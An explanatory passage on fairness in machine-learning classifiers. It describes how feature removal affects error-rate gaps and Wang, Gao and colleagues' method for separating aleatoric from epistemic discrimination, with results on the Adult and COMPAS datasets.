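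Removing the interest rate narrowed the gap by making the model miss more defaults in both groups, especially among low earners. So a gap that shrinks when a feature is removed doesn't mean the feature was causing unfair errors. The shares also depend on the order of removal, because income and interest rates contain some of the same information. Removing the interest rate first could have given it a larger share.

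### Avoidable gaps and the best achievable accuracy

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, ask how much of a gap a developer could avoid. For a given dataset, they estimate the highest accuracy any classifier could reach while keeping differences in FPR and FNR between groups below a chosen limit. They call the discrimination that even this best classifier can't avoid "aleatoric", and the difference between this classifier and an actual model "epistemic" discrimination. Better modelling could remove the epistemic part.

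The calculation has three main steps:

1. Train a model to estimate, from each person's features, the probability of every combination of group and outcome.
2. Use these probabilities to work out which combinations of FPR and FNR a classifier could achieve in each group.
3. Find the most accurate of these combinations that keeps the gaps below the limit, and repeat for other limits to obtain a curve.

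Without the second step, the estimated accuracy was close to 100% at every limit, because the calculation allowed classifiers that can't be built from the features.

The earlier example with base rates of 50% and 10% shows what the curve measures. The best accuracy is 88.6% with no limit on the gaps and 86.1% if the FPRs and FNRs must be equal across groups. No method could avoid this loss of 2.5 points, which comes entirely from the difference in base rates because the feature is equally informative about both groups. An "aleatoric" gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean noisier features. It could also come from errors in the recorded outcomes, which the method assumes are correct.

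On the Adult and COMPAS data, the best existing fairness methods came close to the curve. Wang and colleagues conclude that new methods of this kind can improve little on the existing ones for these datasets. But they trained and tested the classifiers on the same complete dataset, treating it as the whole population. This removes sampling variance, so the experiment can't show how much of a gap comes from having too few examples.

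They then made the data less informative for one group. They erased each feature with a probability of 10% for men in Adult and white defendants in COMPAS, and 10%, 50% or 70% for women and Black defendants. They replaced the missing values with each feature's most common value. As more of one group's data went missing, the highest achievable accuracy fell at a given limit on the gaps between groups. The fairness method they tested could still reduce these gaps, but only with a larger loss of accuracy.
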